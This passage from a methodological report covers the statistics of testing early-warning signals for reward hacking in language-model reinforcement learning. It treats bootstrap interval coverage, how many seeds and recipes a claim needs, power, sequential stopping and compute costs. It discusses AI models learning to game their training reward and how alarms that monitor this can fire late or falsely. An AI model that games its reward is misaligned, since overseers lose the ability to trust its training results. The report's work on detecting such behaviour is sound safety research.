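Very small samples affect the bootstrap interval less for the median. With five runs, the percentile interval for the median is the same as the order-based interval, which runs from the smallest lead to the largest and has 93.75 percent coverage. With ten runs, the percentile interval is too narrow. For the invented leads, it runs from 21 to 61.5 steps, almost the same as the range from the third lead to the eighth, which has only 89 percent coverage. Counting positions in the sorted list is easier and gives a known coverage, so a team has no reason to bootstrap a median from one set of runs.

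### Shares close to 100 percent

If the signal led in every run, it also leads in every resample, so all 10,000 results are 100 percent and the interval has no width. The usual formula fails in the same way. If the signal led in nine of ten runs, the percentile interval is 0.70 to 1.00, compared with 0.555 to 0.998 for the exact interval. The lower limit is 0.70 because about 7 percent of resamples contain three or more failures, but only about 1 percent contain four or more.

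Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that when the true share was 95 percent, the percentile bootstrap interval covered it only 38 percent of the time with 10 observations and 66 percent with 20. Most of the shortfall comes from samples in which the signal leads in every run. A signal that leads in 95 percent of runs will lead in all ten about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10), and the interval then contains only 100 percent. Coverage with ten runs therefore can't exceed about 40 percent, however many resamples the software draws.

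Anglin proposes adding one invented success and one invented failure to the data before resampling. This gives a lower limit of 0.57 for five successes out of five, 0.75 for ten out of ten and 0.58 for nine out of ten. With this change, coverage in Anglin's simulations was at least 95 percent for every sample size and true share tested.

After a perfect record, though, all of the interval's width comes from the invented failure. That is defensible, since the Wilson interval similarly pulls the estimate toward one half, but the exact or Wilson interval is simpler for a single share. Anglin also prefers formulas for shares and keeps this bootstrap for measures without a convenient formula, such as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For an alarm, recall would be the share of hacking runs it caught, and precision would be the share of alarms followed by hacking.

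*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out data analysis in several stages, has one results cell with 20 correct answers out of 20. The paper sensibly calls the percentile interval degenerate, shows the count, and adds an exact one-sided lower bound of 86 percent.

Rates near zero, such as low false alarm rates, cause the same trouble. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) used the bootstrap for error rates in automated checks of scientific code and tested its coverage by simulation. With 110 cases from 56 problems and a true rate of 3 percent, the 95 percent interval contained the true rate only about 80 percent of the time. At that rate, 110 cases contain only three or four errors on average. A team estimating a low false alarm rate should therefore look at the number of false alarms as well as the number of runs.

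### How often bootstrap comparisons give false positives

The best tests of the bootstrap in reinforcement learning examine comparisons between algorithms. Researchers draw two groups from the same set of runs, or from distributions with equal means, and count how often the bootstrap interval for the difference excludes zero, which should happen about 5 percent of the time.

Because the bootstrap's false positive rate was about 10 percent for small groups in their 2018 experiment, Colas and colleagues concluded that nobody should use it with fewer than 20 runs. In another example from the same paper, two versions of DDPG differed by 1,382 points of reward with five seeds each. The bootstrap interval of 795 to 2,692 excluded zero, so the bootstrap detected a difference, while Welch's t-test did not (p = 0.1). With ten seeds each, both tests detected one. The bootstrap was probably right with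 five seeds, but this is weak evidence that it is reliable, because a test that rejects too readily will often detect a real difference with fewer runs.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) repeated the exercise more thoroughly in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They used artificial scores from normal, skewed and two-cluster distributions, and 192 real runs of each of two algorithms on the simulated HalfCheetah robot. The bootstrap's false positive rate stayed high until groups had more than about 40 runs, and they advise against using it for groups smaller than 50.

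In their power tables, the bootstrap detected a true difference of half a standard deviation between groups with normally distributed scores 20.6 percent of the time with five runs per group, against 8.9 percent for Welch's test. With 50 runs per group, the figures were 71.7 and 69.3 percent. The bootstrap's advantage nearly disappears as its false positive rate approaches 5 percent, so most of that advantage was not real sensitivity.

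Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested the bootstrap on whole benchmarks. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic tasks and treated the results as the truth. They then drew 1,000 datasets at each of several sample sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds, and checked whether the bootstrap intervals contained the true overall scores of all eight algorithms at once.

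The number of seeds Jordan and colleagues needed depended on how they weighted the tasks and the algorithms used to put scores on a common scale. Ten seeds per pair were enough when they chose both sets of weights adversarially, by solving a game designed to stop any algorithm from ranking first merely because the weights suited it. But they attribute this result to intervals too wide to distinguish the algorithms. They needed 100 seeds per pair when only the task weights were adversarial. For equal weights, the paper gives 50 in one place and 100 in another.

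### Why the thresholds differ

Much of the difference between recommendations of 20, 50 and 100 runs comes from how much error the researchers accept. For two groups from the same normal distribution, the percentile bootstrap gives false positives about 12 percent of the time with 5 runs per group, 8 percent with 10, 6 percent with 20 and 5.5 percent with 50. The rate falls gradually, with no threshold at any of these sizes. The choice between 20 and 50 runs therefore depends on whether a researcher can accept 6 percent or wants to be closer to 5 percent.

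The shape of the distribution also matters, and more runs do not always help. When Colas and colleagues compared normal scores with skewed scores that had a larger spread, tests of the mean, including the t-tests, gave false positives about 10 percent of the time even with large samples. They therefore prefer Welch's test as the method that fails least, and suggest a stricter significance level, such as 1 percent, to allow for the remaining error.

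Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the bootstrap's weakness with few runs worse. To keep the chance of any error across all the intervals below 5 percent, Jordan and colleagues divided 5 percent by 8 × 14 = 112, which gives each interval a target miss rate of 0.045 percent. The limits then depend on the extreme tails of the resampled results, which are least reliable when the sample is small. For a mean of ten runs from a normal distribution, an ordinary 95 percent bootstrap interval misses about 10 percent of the time, twice as often as it should. At the stricter level, it would miss about 1 percent of the time, roughly twenty times the target rate. Averaging over 14 tasks reduces this problem in their experiment but probably doesn't remove it.

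*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), which tests many signals, corrects for 11 comparisons by widening each bootstrap interval to a nominal 99.5 percent. For a separate family of 34 comparisons based on eight seeds, the study drew 200,000 resamples. Dividing a 5 percent error rate among those 34 comparisons would give each interval a nominal miss rate of 0.15 percent, but the actual rate would be about 2 percent if the differences between seeds were normally distributed. Drawing more resamples makes the estimates of the extreme percentiles more precise, but it doesn't correct the miss rate, because every resample comes from the same eight seeds.

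### The case for the bootstrap when there are many tasks

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls bootstrap intervals "often more robust", especially for results that combine several tasks. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* advises using the bootstrap by default for most comparisons, then checking whether the data would allow a more powerful method such as a t-interval. Its example uses 30 runs, at which the percentile interval for a bell-shaped distribution has about 94 percent coverage. The advice is reasonable for that many runs but would be poor for five.

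*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) makes the most influential case for the bootstrap. It addresses the common situation in which researchers have many tasks but can do only a few runs of each. It uses a stratified bootstrap, which resamples each task's runs separately, so that every resample contains the same tasks with the same number of runs. To summarize the results, it recommends the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest.

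Agarwal and colleagues (2021) tested how often bootstrap intervals contain the true value, using a set of 200 runs on 26 Atari games and treating the result from all 200 as the truth. They repeatedly drew a few runs, calculated the interval, and checked whether it contained that result. Intervals for the combined score were reliable with about 5 to 10 runs per game. Intervals for a single game needed about 20 to 30 runs, close to what Colas and colleagues advised in 2018.

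Having many tasks helps because each one provides evidence about the size of the random variation. Five runs of one task give four independent deviations from the mean, but five runs of each of 26 tasks give 104. The right standard-error multiplier for a 95 percent interval is then 1.98 instead of 2.78, so using 1.96 does little harm. Averaging over tasks also brings the combined score closer to a normal distribution. The resampled variance is still only 4/5 of what it should be, because each task has only five runs. If the tasks were about equally noisy, an interval for their mean would have about 92 percent coverage with five runs per task and 94 percent with ten, compared with 84 and 90 percent for one task.

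A study of one warning signal under one recipe has only one task, so it lacks this advantage. Even with many recipes, the stratified interval covers only new seeds of those recipes, not a new recipe.

The interquartile mean is also a poor summary of lead times, because it discards the runs with the latest alarms, which matter most for safety. For the ten invented leads, dropping the two smallest and the two largest leaves an average of 39 steps. If the alarm in run 6 had come 60 steps late instead of 6, the ordinary mean would have fallen from 41.0 to 35.6, but the interquartile mean would not have changed. Ignoring extreme scores makes sense when one lucky game could dominate a benchmark average, but a team relying on an alarm needs to know if it came very late in one run.

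### Better intervals from the same runs

*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* says that the percentile interval "badly under-covers in small samples" and that there are better alternatives. According to Diez, who works on the OpenIntro statistics textbooks, Hesterberg found that the t-interval did better than the percentile bootstrap for samples smaller than about 35. Several versions of the bootstrap correct specific faults.

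The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, corrects for skewness and bias by reading its limits at different percentiles. Instead of the 2.5th percentile, for which z = −1.96, it uses the percentile

Φ(b + (b + z)/(1 − a(b + z))),

where Φ converts a z-value into a probability. The bias term b depends on the share of resampled results that fall below the observed one. The acceleration a measures skewness, which the software estimates by leaving out one run at a time. For the ten invented leads, both terms are about 0.012, and the limits move to the 2.9th and 97.9th percentiles. This shifts the interval up by less than one step and leaves it about as narrow as before.

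BCa therefore does not solve the problem of small samples. In Anglin's simulations, it improved coverage for shares but remained unreliable below about 50 observations when the true share was 90 percent, and below about 75 when it was 95 percent. Agarwal and colleagues found that it did worse than the plain percentile interval with few runs. One likely reason is that a and b are estimates, and a handful of runs gives poor estimates of skewness. If every run succeeds, b is undefined.

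The bootstrap-t addresses both the skewness and the multiplier. For each resample, it subtracts the original mean from the resampled mean and divides by that resample's own standard error. The percentiles of these values replace the multipliers from Student's table, and they can differ in size between the lower and upper limits if the leads are skewed. The coverage error of each limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the sample size n grows, compared with 1/√n for the percentile interval.

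The bootstrap-t is unreliable with few runs because the standard error of a resample can be close to zero. With three runs, 11 percent of resamples repeat one run three times, so their standard error is exactly zero and the calculation fails. With five runs, only 0.16 percent repeat a single run throughout, but another 3.2 percent contain one run four times and a second run once. If the leads in those two runs are close together, they produce a huge multiplier and an interval that may be too wide to use. The bootstrap-t is a better choice with ten or twenty runs and visibly skewed leads.

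A smoothed bootstrap adds a little random noise to each resampled lead, so the results are no longer limited to a few fixed values. If the noise has a standard deviation of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the leads, it also restores the missing variance. For the invented leads, the noise has a standard deviation of about 9 steps. Coverage for bell-shaped leads then rises from 84 to about 88 percent with five runs and from 90 to about 92 percent with ten. It stays below 95 percent because the multiplier is still 1.96. Smoothing does not suit the share of runs that lead, because each run either leads or doesn't.

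### Resampling runs, recipes and checkpoints

The resampling unit usually matters more than the choice among these corrections. If a statistic uses many checkpoints from each run, as the 200-checkpoint comparison by Beigi and colleagues did, a bootstrap that draws single checkpoints repeats the error of pseudoreplication. A cluster bootstrap draws whole runs with all their checkpoints. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* follows this principle by keeping all of a seed's measurements in one unit.

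Whole-run resampling removes the largest error but still needs a reasonable number of runs. Anglin simulated groups of 5 to 50 people who each wrote about 30 texts, with a within-person correlation of about 0.1. Intervals computed as if the texts were independent covered the true rate only about 65 percent of the time. The cluster bootstrap did much better, but its coverage was below 90 percent with fewer than 20 people and never reached 95 percent.

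*DMAIC-Bench* found slightly better results in a simulation matched to its own data. The cluster bootstrap had 91 percent coverage with 12 cases and 92 percent with 15, while a t-interval based on the number of cases had 93 to 95 percent. Both studies imply that with a dozen runs, the interval is still somewhat too narrow even when the right unit is resampled. If each run supplies only one number, such as its lead, the cluster bootstrap is the same as the ordinary one.

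A two-level bootstrap draws recipes first and then draws runs within each chosen recipe. It suits a claim about new recipes. In the earlier example with eight recipes of ten runs each, the signal led in every run of six recipes and in no run of the other two. The interval depends almost entirely on what the team resamples:

| What the team resamples | 95% percentile interval for the share led |
|---|---|
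| Runs within each recipe, keeping all eight recipes | 75% to 75% |
| All 80 runs together | 65% to 84% |
| Recipes, then runs within them | 38% to 100% |

The stratified interval has zero width because all runs of the same recipe gave the same answer. New seeds of these eight recipes would probably change little, as the interval implies, but zero width overstates the certainty. Only the last interval applies to a ninth recipe, and it is close to the exact interval for six successes in eight, 35 to 97 percent.

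When runs of the same recipe differ, the two-level method tends to give wider intervals than drawing recipes alone. Each recipe's observed average already includes some luck from its runs, and redrawing the runs adds more. The extra width can compensate for the intervals' usual narrowness. In Anglin's simulation with 20 people and 30 texts each, with the invented successes and failures included, coverage was 94.7 percent for the two-level method and 91.7 percent for the cluster method. With about three texts per person, the two-level method was too cautious. The two-level method also helps little if a team has two or three recipes, because the first level then has almost nothing to draw from.

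Block resampling works inside a single run. It cuts the series of measurements into stretches of, for example, 20 consecutive steps and resamples whole stretches, so neighbouring measurements stay together. This can show how much a signal fluctuates during a stable period before any hacking, which helps a team set a threshold that noise alone will rarely cross. It cannot give an interval for the lead time, because the lead time depends on the order of events, and rearranging stretches of a run in which the model learns to hack would put late behaviour before early behaviour.

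All of these methods resample or slightly alter the runs a team already has. In the recipe discussed earlier, the signal leads by about 60 steps in 80 percent of runs and comes about 40 steps late in the rest. A third of all five-run samples from it contain only early alarms. Resampling such a sample never produces a late alarm, BCa detects no skewness that would indicate one, and smoothing moves each lead by only a few steps. The exact interval for the share of runs in which the signal leads does better here, since its lower limit is 48 percent when the signal leads in all five runs, which allows for late alarms.

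### Matching the method to the quantity and the number of runs

These choices assume one number per run and a single comparison planned in advance.

| Quantity | Number of runs | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Share led, or false alarm rate | Any | Exact or Wilson interval, with the raw count |
| Mean lead | 2 to 5 | List every lead; a t-interval if a bell curve is plausible |
| Mean lead | 6 to 19 | t-interval with a plot of the leads |
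| Mean lead, clearly skewed | 20 or more | Bootstrap-t, with the t-interval for comparison |
| Median lead | 6 or more | Order-based interval |
| Statistic with no formula | Fewer than 20 | List the value for each run, or label the bootstrap interval as probably too narrow |
| Statistic with no formula | 20 to 49 | Bootstrap of whole runs, allowing for slightly low coverage |
| Statistic with no formula | 50 or more | Bootstrap of whole runs |
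| Average over a fixed set of many recipes | 5 to 10 per recipe | Stratified bootstrap |
| Result for a new recipe | Count recipes, not runs | One number per recipe, then the rows above |

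## Deciding how many seeds to run

The number of runs a team should train depends on the claim it hopes to make. Five runs may be enough to show that a signal comes before hacking more often than not. Showing that it does so in more than 90 percent of hacking runs can take nearly 200 runs, even if the signal is very good.

### How many hacking runs a claim needs

Suppose the team wants to show, with one-sided 95 percent confidence, that the true share led is above some threshold p. If the share were only p, all n hacking runs would still be led with probability p^n. A perfect record is convincing when that probability is at most 5 percent, so the smallest sufficient n comes from

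p^n = 0.05, or n = ln(0.05)/ln(p).

For a threshold of 80 percent, this gives 13.4, so the team needs 14 runs. (The exact intervals given earlier allow only 2.5 percent on each side, which is why five out of five passes the 50 percent test here although its interval starts at 48 percent.)

A plan that allows misses needs more runs. With one miss allowed, the chance of a passing record is p^n + n × p^(n − 1) × (1 − p), and the team again chooses the smallest n that keeps this chance below 5 percent. The percentages in brackets show how often a signal with a true share of 95 percent would pass.

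| Share to exceed | No misses allowed | One miss allowed | Two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 runs (77%) | 8 runs (94%) | 11 runs (98%) |
| 80% | 14 runs (49%) | 22 runs (70%) | 30 runs (81%) |
| 90% | 29 runs (23%) | 46 runs (32%) | 61 runs (41%) |
| 95% | 59 runs (5%) | 93 runs (5%) | 124 runs (5%) |

The invented signal led in nine of ten hacking runs, which passes the 50 percent test but falls far short of the 80 percent test. If the team needs 20 steps of warning, the signal counts as succeeding in only eight of the ten runs. That narrowly fails even the 50 percent test, because a signal with two misses needs at least 11 runs to pass.

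The same table applies to false alarms. To show that the alarm stays silent in more than 80 percent of runs without hacking, a team needs 14 such runs if none has a false alarm, or 22 if one does.

### Power, and which threshold is worth the cost

The bracketed figures are the power of each plan. A team that trains 29 hacking runs and allows no misses will reject a signal with a true share of 95 percent about three times out of four, because 0.95^29 is only 0.23. Allowing more misses raises the power, but slowly, because 95 percent is close to the 90 percent the team is trying to rule out.

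Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power. If p₀ is the threshold and p₁ the true share, the normal approximation gives

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₁ − p₀)]².

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5 percent one-sided error rate and the 0.84 to 80 percent power. With p₀ = 0.90 and p₁ = 0.95, the result is about 183 runs. The exact binomial calculation gives a similar number, with 81 percent power at 179 runs if up to 11 misses are allowed.

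The 50 percent threshold is useful for screening because eight hacking runs are enough to drop most signals that do no better than chance, and a signal with a true share of 90 percent would still pass 81 percent of the time. But passing is weak evidence that a signal is useful, since even the uninformative alarm at step 1 would pass.

For a signal that prompts someone to read a sample of rollouts, flagging 80 percent of hacking runs is a sensible target. Testing whether a signal exceeds that target with adequate power takes 30 hacking runs if the true share it flags is 95 percent, and about 83 if it is 90 percent.

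Raising the threshold from 80 to 90 percent requires about six times as many hacking runs, which is rarely worth it for one recipe. A team that expects to repeat the recipe 20 times would have to train about 150 extra hacking runs to learn how far it can trust the alarm, when someone could instead check all 20 repeats by hand. The higher threshold makes more sense when a team will reuse a recipe hundreds of times without supervision, or when a single missed warning would be very damaging.

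### Comparing two means

Some claims are about an average instead of a share. For example, a team that wants to show that a change to the reward delays the onset of hacking may compare two groups (often called arms) of n runs each, one with the change and one without.

If single runs have standard deviation s in both arms, the difference between the two means has a standard error of s × √(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5 percent level calls the difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80 percent of the time, the true difference d has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off:

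d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s × √(2/n).

Solving for n gives the number of runs per arm:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)², or about 15.7 × (s/d)².

Verma applies this formula to test scores with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per arm, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99 (or 98 if the multipliers are rounded first). Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds needed. The formula slightly underestimates the number for small groups because it uses a normal distribution instead of Student's t distribution, so the 5-point gain actually needs 17 seeds per arm.

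The table correctly lists 16 seeds per arm for detecting a 5-point gain, although a caption in Verma's book describes such a gain as already defensible with three. With three seeds per arm, the test would detect a true 5-point gain less than a quarter of the time, and would exaggerate the gain when it did. If the measured standard deviation equaled its true value of 5 points, a difference would have to exceed 11 points to be significant.

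The formula works the same way for onset steps. The standard deviation estimated earlier from the errors in *SimHack* was about 60 steps, for a recipe with a typical onset at step 150. With that spread, detecting a 30-step delay would take 63 runs per arm. Detecting a doubling of the onset step, which is roughly what the best prompt orders achieved in that study, would take only about four per arm. The factor of 2 drops out when comparing the mean lead in one recipe with a fixed value, such as zero, because only one mean is uncertain. If the standard deviation is 30 steps and the true mean lead is 20 steps, it takes about 18 hacking runs to show that the lead is above zero.

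Verma warns that the formula needs the standard deviation between independent runs. A team cannot calculate how many seeds it needs from how much a score varies between checkpoints of one run, between prompts, or between random samples of test questions.

Reducing that standard deviation can help more than adding runs. Verma's 4-bit runs varied less, so the same claim needed about 7 seeds instead of 56. But the 4-bit version is a different recipe, and a signal that works there still needs to be tested at ordinary precision. A safer way to need fewer runs is to measure each one more precisely, for example by measuring the hack rate on more rollouts, which reduces the variation due to measurement error.

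### Why pilot runs mislead

The standard deviation can be much smaller than Verma's 5 points. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to carry out machine learning projects, using three seeds from the same starting checkpoint. The simpler of its two training methods had success rates of 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8 percent, a standard deviation of 1.0 point. With that standard deviation, detecting a 2-point gain would take four seeds per arm by the formula, or five or six with the t distribution, instead of 99.

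However, a standard deviation from three runs is a weak basis for a plan. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half to six times the estimate. For *MLToolBench*, that is 0.5 to 6.3 points, and detecting the same 2-point gain at 6.3 points would take about 155 seeds per arm.

For the Greek model, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that confirming their largest effect (6.3 points) with 90 percent power would take about 11 seeds per arm, and that a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. They did not have the resources for either. Across the 95 percent interval for their standard deviation, the number of seeds needed to confirm the largest effect ranges from 3 to about 400 per arm.

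Five pilot runs are better, but their estimates of the standard deviations can still be far off. Colas and colleagues considered two algorithms whose true means differ by 0.9 standard deviations. A one-sided test with 80 percent power needs 17 seeds per arm. If the pilot estimates of both standard deviations are 40 percent too low, the calculation gives only 7 seeds, and the team would then detect the difference a little less than half the time.

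That example is somewhat pessimistic. A five-run pilot gives an estimate at least 40 percent too low about one time in six, but two independent pilots would both do so only about 3 percent of the time. The one-in-six figure applies to a team studying a single recipe, because it has only one pilot.

Colas and colleagues recommend 20 pilot runs and a larger final sample than the formula suggests. Twenty pilot runs narrow the uncertainty in the required number of runs to between 0.6 and 2.1 times the estimate, compared with 0.4 to 8.3 times for five. But 20 large training runs may take more compute than the experiment they are meant to plan. A precaution that needs only five pilot runs is to multiply their standard deviation by 1.56 before using the formula. The true standard deviation will then exceed the value used for planning only about 20 percent of the time, but the formula will call for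 2.4 times as many runs.

In their comparison of two versions of DDPG, Colas and colleagues estimated the difference d from the five-seed pilot and calculated that ten seeds per version would raise the power from 49 to 81 percent. But teams tend to follow up pilots that look promising, and those pilots overestimate the effect on average. It is safer to set d to the smallest difference that would change a decision. If a 10-step delay in hacking would not affect how anyone trains the model, the experiment does not need to detect it.

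### Runs that never hack, and the total cost

The counts for the share led include only hacking runs, so a team has to train more runs than the table lists. If 60 percent of runs hack, getting 29 hacking runs takes 29/0.6, or about 48, runs on average. But 48 runs would include at least 29 hacking runs only slightly more than half the time. To be 90 percent sure of having enough, the team should plan for about 56. It can also keep training until it has 29 hacking runs, provided that the decision to stop does not depend on whether the signal led.

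The other runs are still useful because they show how often the alarm sounds without hacking. With 19 such runs and no false alarms, the team could be 95 percent confident that the false alarm rate is below 15 percent.

The compute records of Deng and colleagues give a realistic idea of how much compute a run takes. Their runs with the 4-billion-parameter model and the self-written tests took about 49 hours of A100 GPU time each, and those with the 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 13. The next table assumes a hacking rate of 60 percent.

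| Goal | Hacking runs and misses allowed | Total runs | GPU-hours, 4B model | GPU-hours, 0.6B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share above 50% | 8, with one miss | 13 | 640 | 170 |
| Share above 80% | 30, with two misses | 50 | 2,450 | 670 |
| Share above 90%, perfect record | 29, with no misses | 48 | 2,350 | 640 |
| Share above 90%, with 80% power | 179, with eleven misses | 298 | 14,600 | 4,000 |

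The second and third plans need almost the same amount of compute, but a signal with a true share of 95 percent passes the second 81 percent of the time and the third only 23 percent. With the larger model, the last plan would use over 60 percent more GPU time than Deng and colleagues used for their whole dataset.

Each of their runs used four GPUs, so a run with the larger model took about 12 hours. Fifty of these runs in a row on one four-GPU machine would take almost four weeks. Longer runs use more compute, and their ten 400-step runs of the larger model with the minimal-code loophole took about 74 GPU-hours each. A team can save money by ending a run soon after hacking is established, but only if it sets that rule in advance and lets the other runs continue to the planned last step.

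### More seeds or more recipes

The calculations so far concern one recipe. A team that wants to know whether the signal works for other recipes has to divide its budget between seeds and recipes.

Let B be the variance of the true mean lead between recipes, and W the variance of the lead between runs of the same recipe. With R recipes and n hacking runs of each, the variance of the overall mean lead is

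B/R + W/(Rn).

The second term depends only on the total number of runs, Rn, but the first shrinks only when the team adds recipes. Suppose the team can do 20 hacking runs, and B and W are both 900, so the standard deviation of leads is 30 steps both between recipes and within them.

| Recipes | Runs per recipe | Standard error (steps) | 95% margin of error (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 31 | cannot be estimated |
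| 2 | 10 | 22 | ±283 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | ±52 |
| 10 | 2 | 12 | ±26 |
| 20 | 1 | 9 | ±20 |

Each margin is the standard error multiplied by the Student's t value for the number of recipes. With two recipes, that value is 12.7, because two numbers give only a very rough estimate of how much recipes differ.

The one-recipe design is the most misleading. Its 20 runs would give a standard error of about √(900/20), or 7 steps, which is correct for that recipe. The true standard error for recipes in general is 31 steps, but data from a single recipe can't show this.

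One run of each of 20 recipes gives the smallest standard error, but a team with one run per recipe can't tell whether a late alarm is typical of the recipe or bad luck with the seed. For each new recipe, someone also has to build the environment, find its loophole and write a detector for the hacks. If this setup takes as much work as k runs, the most efficient number of runs per recipe is √(k × W/B). When W and B are equal, that is two runs per recipe for k = 4 and three for k = 9.

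A team that will keep using one recipe should still use all its runs on that recipe, but a team hoping to publish a general warning signal would learn more from ten recipes with two seeds each than from two recipes with ten seeds each.

### Adding seeds until a result appears

The team with nine successes out of ten could train 12 more hacking runs, and if all of them succeeded, 21 out of 22 would pass the 80 percent test. This is legitimate if the team planned from the start to train 22 runs and allow one miss, but not if it would have stopped at 14 after a perfect record and is continuing only because of the miss.

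Suppose the true share is exactly 80 percent, so that passing the test would be an error. A perfect record in 14 runs happens 4.4 percent of the time. If the team continues to 22 runs whenever it has exactly one miss, it passes another 2.6 percent of the time, for a total of 7.0 percent. Extending again to 30 runs, with two misses allowed, brings the total to 8.6 percent. Each test alone has an error rate below 5 percent, but the team gets several chances to pass. Comparisons of means have the same problem. With five equally spaced looks at the data, each at the 5 percent level, two identical recipes will appear to differ at least once about 14 percent of the time.

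A sequential design allows several looks at the data but makes each one stricter, so that the total chance of a false positive stays within 5 percent. For the 80 percent threshold, the team could pass the signal after 17 hacking runs if there were no misses, and otherwise continue to 23 with one miss allowed. If the true share were 80 percent, the signal would pass at the first look 2.3 percent of the time and at the second 2.5 percent, a total of 4.8 percent. The option to stop early therefore raises the maximum number of runs from 22, under the fixed plan, to 23. The team can always stop once the signal has too many misses to pass, because giving up early cannot create a false positive.

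*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) compares algorithms using a sequential design built on the permutation test. The test compares the observed difference between two groups with the differences that random labels would give. With five runs per algorithm, the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or 0.8 percent, which occurs when the actual grouping gives the largest difference of the 126 possible groupings.

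AdaStop works in up to K rounds and trains N new runs of each algorithm in every round. After each round, it shuffles the algorithm labels within each round's batch of scores and compares the actual difference between the algorithms with the differences after shuffling. It divides the 5 percent error rate equally between the rounds and carries any unused part forward. With six rounds of five runs, the first round gets 0.83 percent, so AdaStop can stop there only if the actual grouping gives the largest difference. With five rounds of four runs, it cannot stop after the first round, because eight scores can be split into two groups of four in only 35 ways. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2.9 percent, which is above the first round's 1 percent share.

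Mathieu and colleagues tested this on recorded scores of two algorithms, SAC and TD3, for the simulated HalfCheetah robot. With up to five rounds of four runs, AdaStop detected the difference 82 percent of the time and used about 12 runs per algorithm on average. Tests with a fixed sample size needed 15 for 80 percent power. The reduction is modest, and a comparison could still use all 20 runs per algorithm. AdaStop saves more runs when the difference is obvious. In another experiment on the same robot, five runs per algorithm were enough to decide every comparison that involved SAC.

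AdaStop controls the error rate exactly if the two algorithms have identical score distributions, but only approximately if the distributions have equal means and different shapes. In simulations where the means were equal but one algorithm did much better in a tenth of its runs, AdaStop reported a difference up to 20 percent of the time. Mathieu and colleagues recommend planning for at least 30 runs per algorithm in total, although the test may stop long before that. This advice is important for a team comparing mean lead times, because lead times with occasional very late alarms have a similar shape.

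### When a run is too expensive to repeat

One objection to running 30 seeds is that nobody can train a frontier model that many times. Few researchers do so even with small models. Mathieu and colleagues examined 18 conference papers from 2022 that used simulated robots, and 11 of them had only three to five runs. They accept that many repetitions are impossible when training lasts weeks or months.

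Small-model runs can make up for some of the missing large-model runs. They can show that a signal usually fires late or fires in every run, and they take little enough compute to test the alarm rule and the analysis before a large-model run begins. They may also help predict onset. The ten small-model runs behind the *SimHack* simulator took about 133 GPU-hours. The simulator's ranking of eight recipes for the larger model had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ranking. Using five real runs of each recipe gave a correlation of 0.67 and would take about 1,960 GPU-hours.

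But the simulator also needed information about the larger model. Before training, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 rollouts for each of 992 problems, or about a million. About 20 ordinary training runs produce that many rollouts, and the 133 GPU-hours do not include them. The study also predicted when hacking would start but did not predict whether a warning signal would come first. A signal could depend on an ability that a small model acquires late but a large one has from the beginning.

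Evidence is mixed on whether the spread between seeds carries over from small models to large ones. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, using three seeds for each of three rules about which tests the reward includes. The standard deviation of the main score was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for the smaller model and at most 0.5 for the larger one. Using the smaller model to choose the number of seeds for the larger one would therefore have been cautious. But the models in *MLToolBench* and the Greek study both had about 35 billion parameters, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 4.4 points. The formula would require 19 times as many seeds for the Greek study, so model size alone is a poor guide to how many seeds to run.

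One large run is enough for some measurements. Verma reports a single-seed result for the average number of tokens accepted when a small model drafts tokens and the main model checks them. This average varied little between prompts or sampling settings, so testing many prompts gave a precise answer. Verma does not extend this exception to claims that a training method is stable across runs. Whether a signal comes before hacking is also a property of the whole training run, so testing more prompts doesn't help. If the signal comes first in one large run, the one-sided 95 percent lower limit for the true share of runs in which it does so is 5 percent.

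A laboratory can learn more from its large runs by saving a checkpoint before hacking becomes common and continuing from it with several seeds, which repeats only the last part of training. The continuations show how much the alarm and the onset of hacking vary after the checkpoint. They leave out random variation from earlier steps, so they probably make the signal look more consistent than it is.

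The laboratory can also keep one signal and one threshold fixed, and record the alarm and the onset in every large model it trains. Each model is usually a new recipe with one run, which is the most efficient design in the table of seeds and recipes for a claim about recipes in general. If the alarm came before the onset in all of fourteen hacking runs, that would support a claim that it comes first more than 80 percent of the time among recipes like those the laboratory has used. The record would take time to build but would need no extra training runs.

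## Testing the signal against the step count and against other signals

The invented signal came before onset in nine of the ten hacking runs. A signal equally likely to come before or after onset would do at least that well with probability 11/1,024 (p = 0.011). This is a sign test, which uses only the sign of each lead time. The result is unlikely for a signal with 50/50 timing, but a worthless signal can also come first just by always firing early, as the alarm at step 1 did in the earlier example.

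### An alarm that only counts steps

Suppose a timer sounds at step 100 in every run. It comes before all ten onsets, by at least 22 steps.

| | Signal | Timer at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Came before onset | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Came at least 20 steps before | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median lead (steps) | 38 | 51.5 |
| Standard deviation of leads (steps) | 29.6 | 22.5 |
| Sounded in runs without hacking | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

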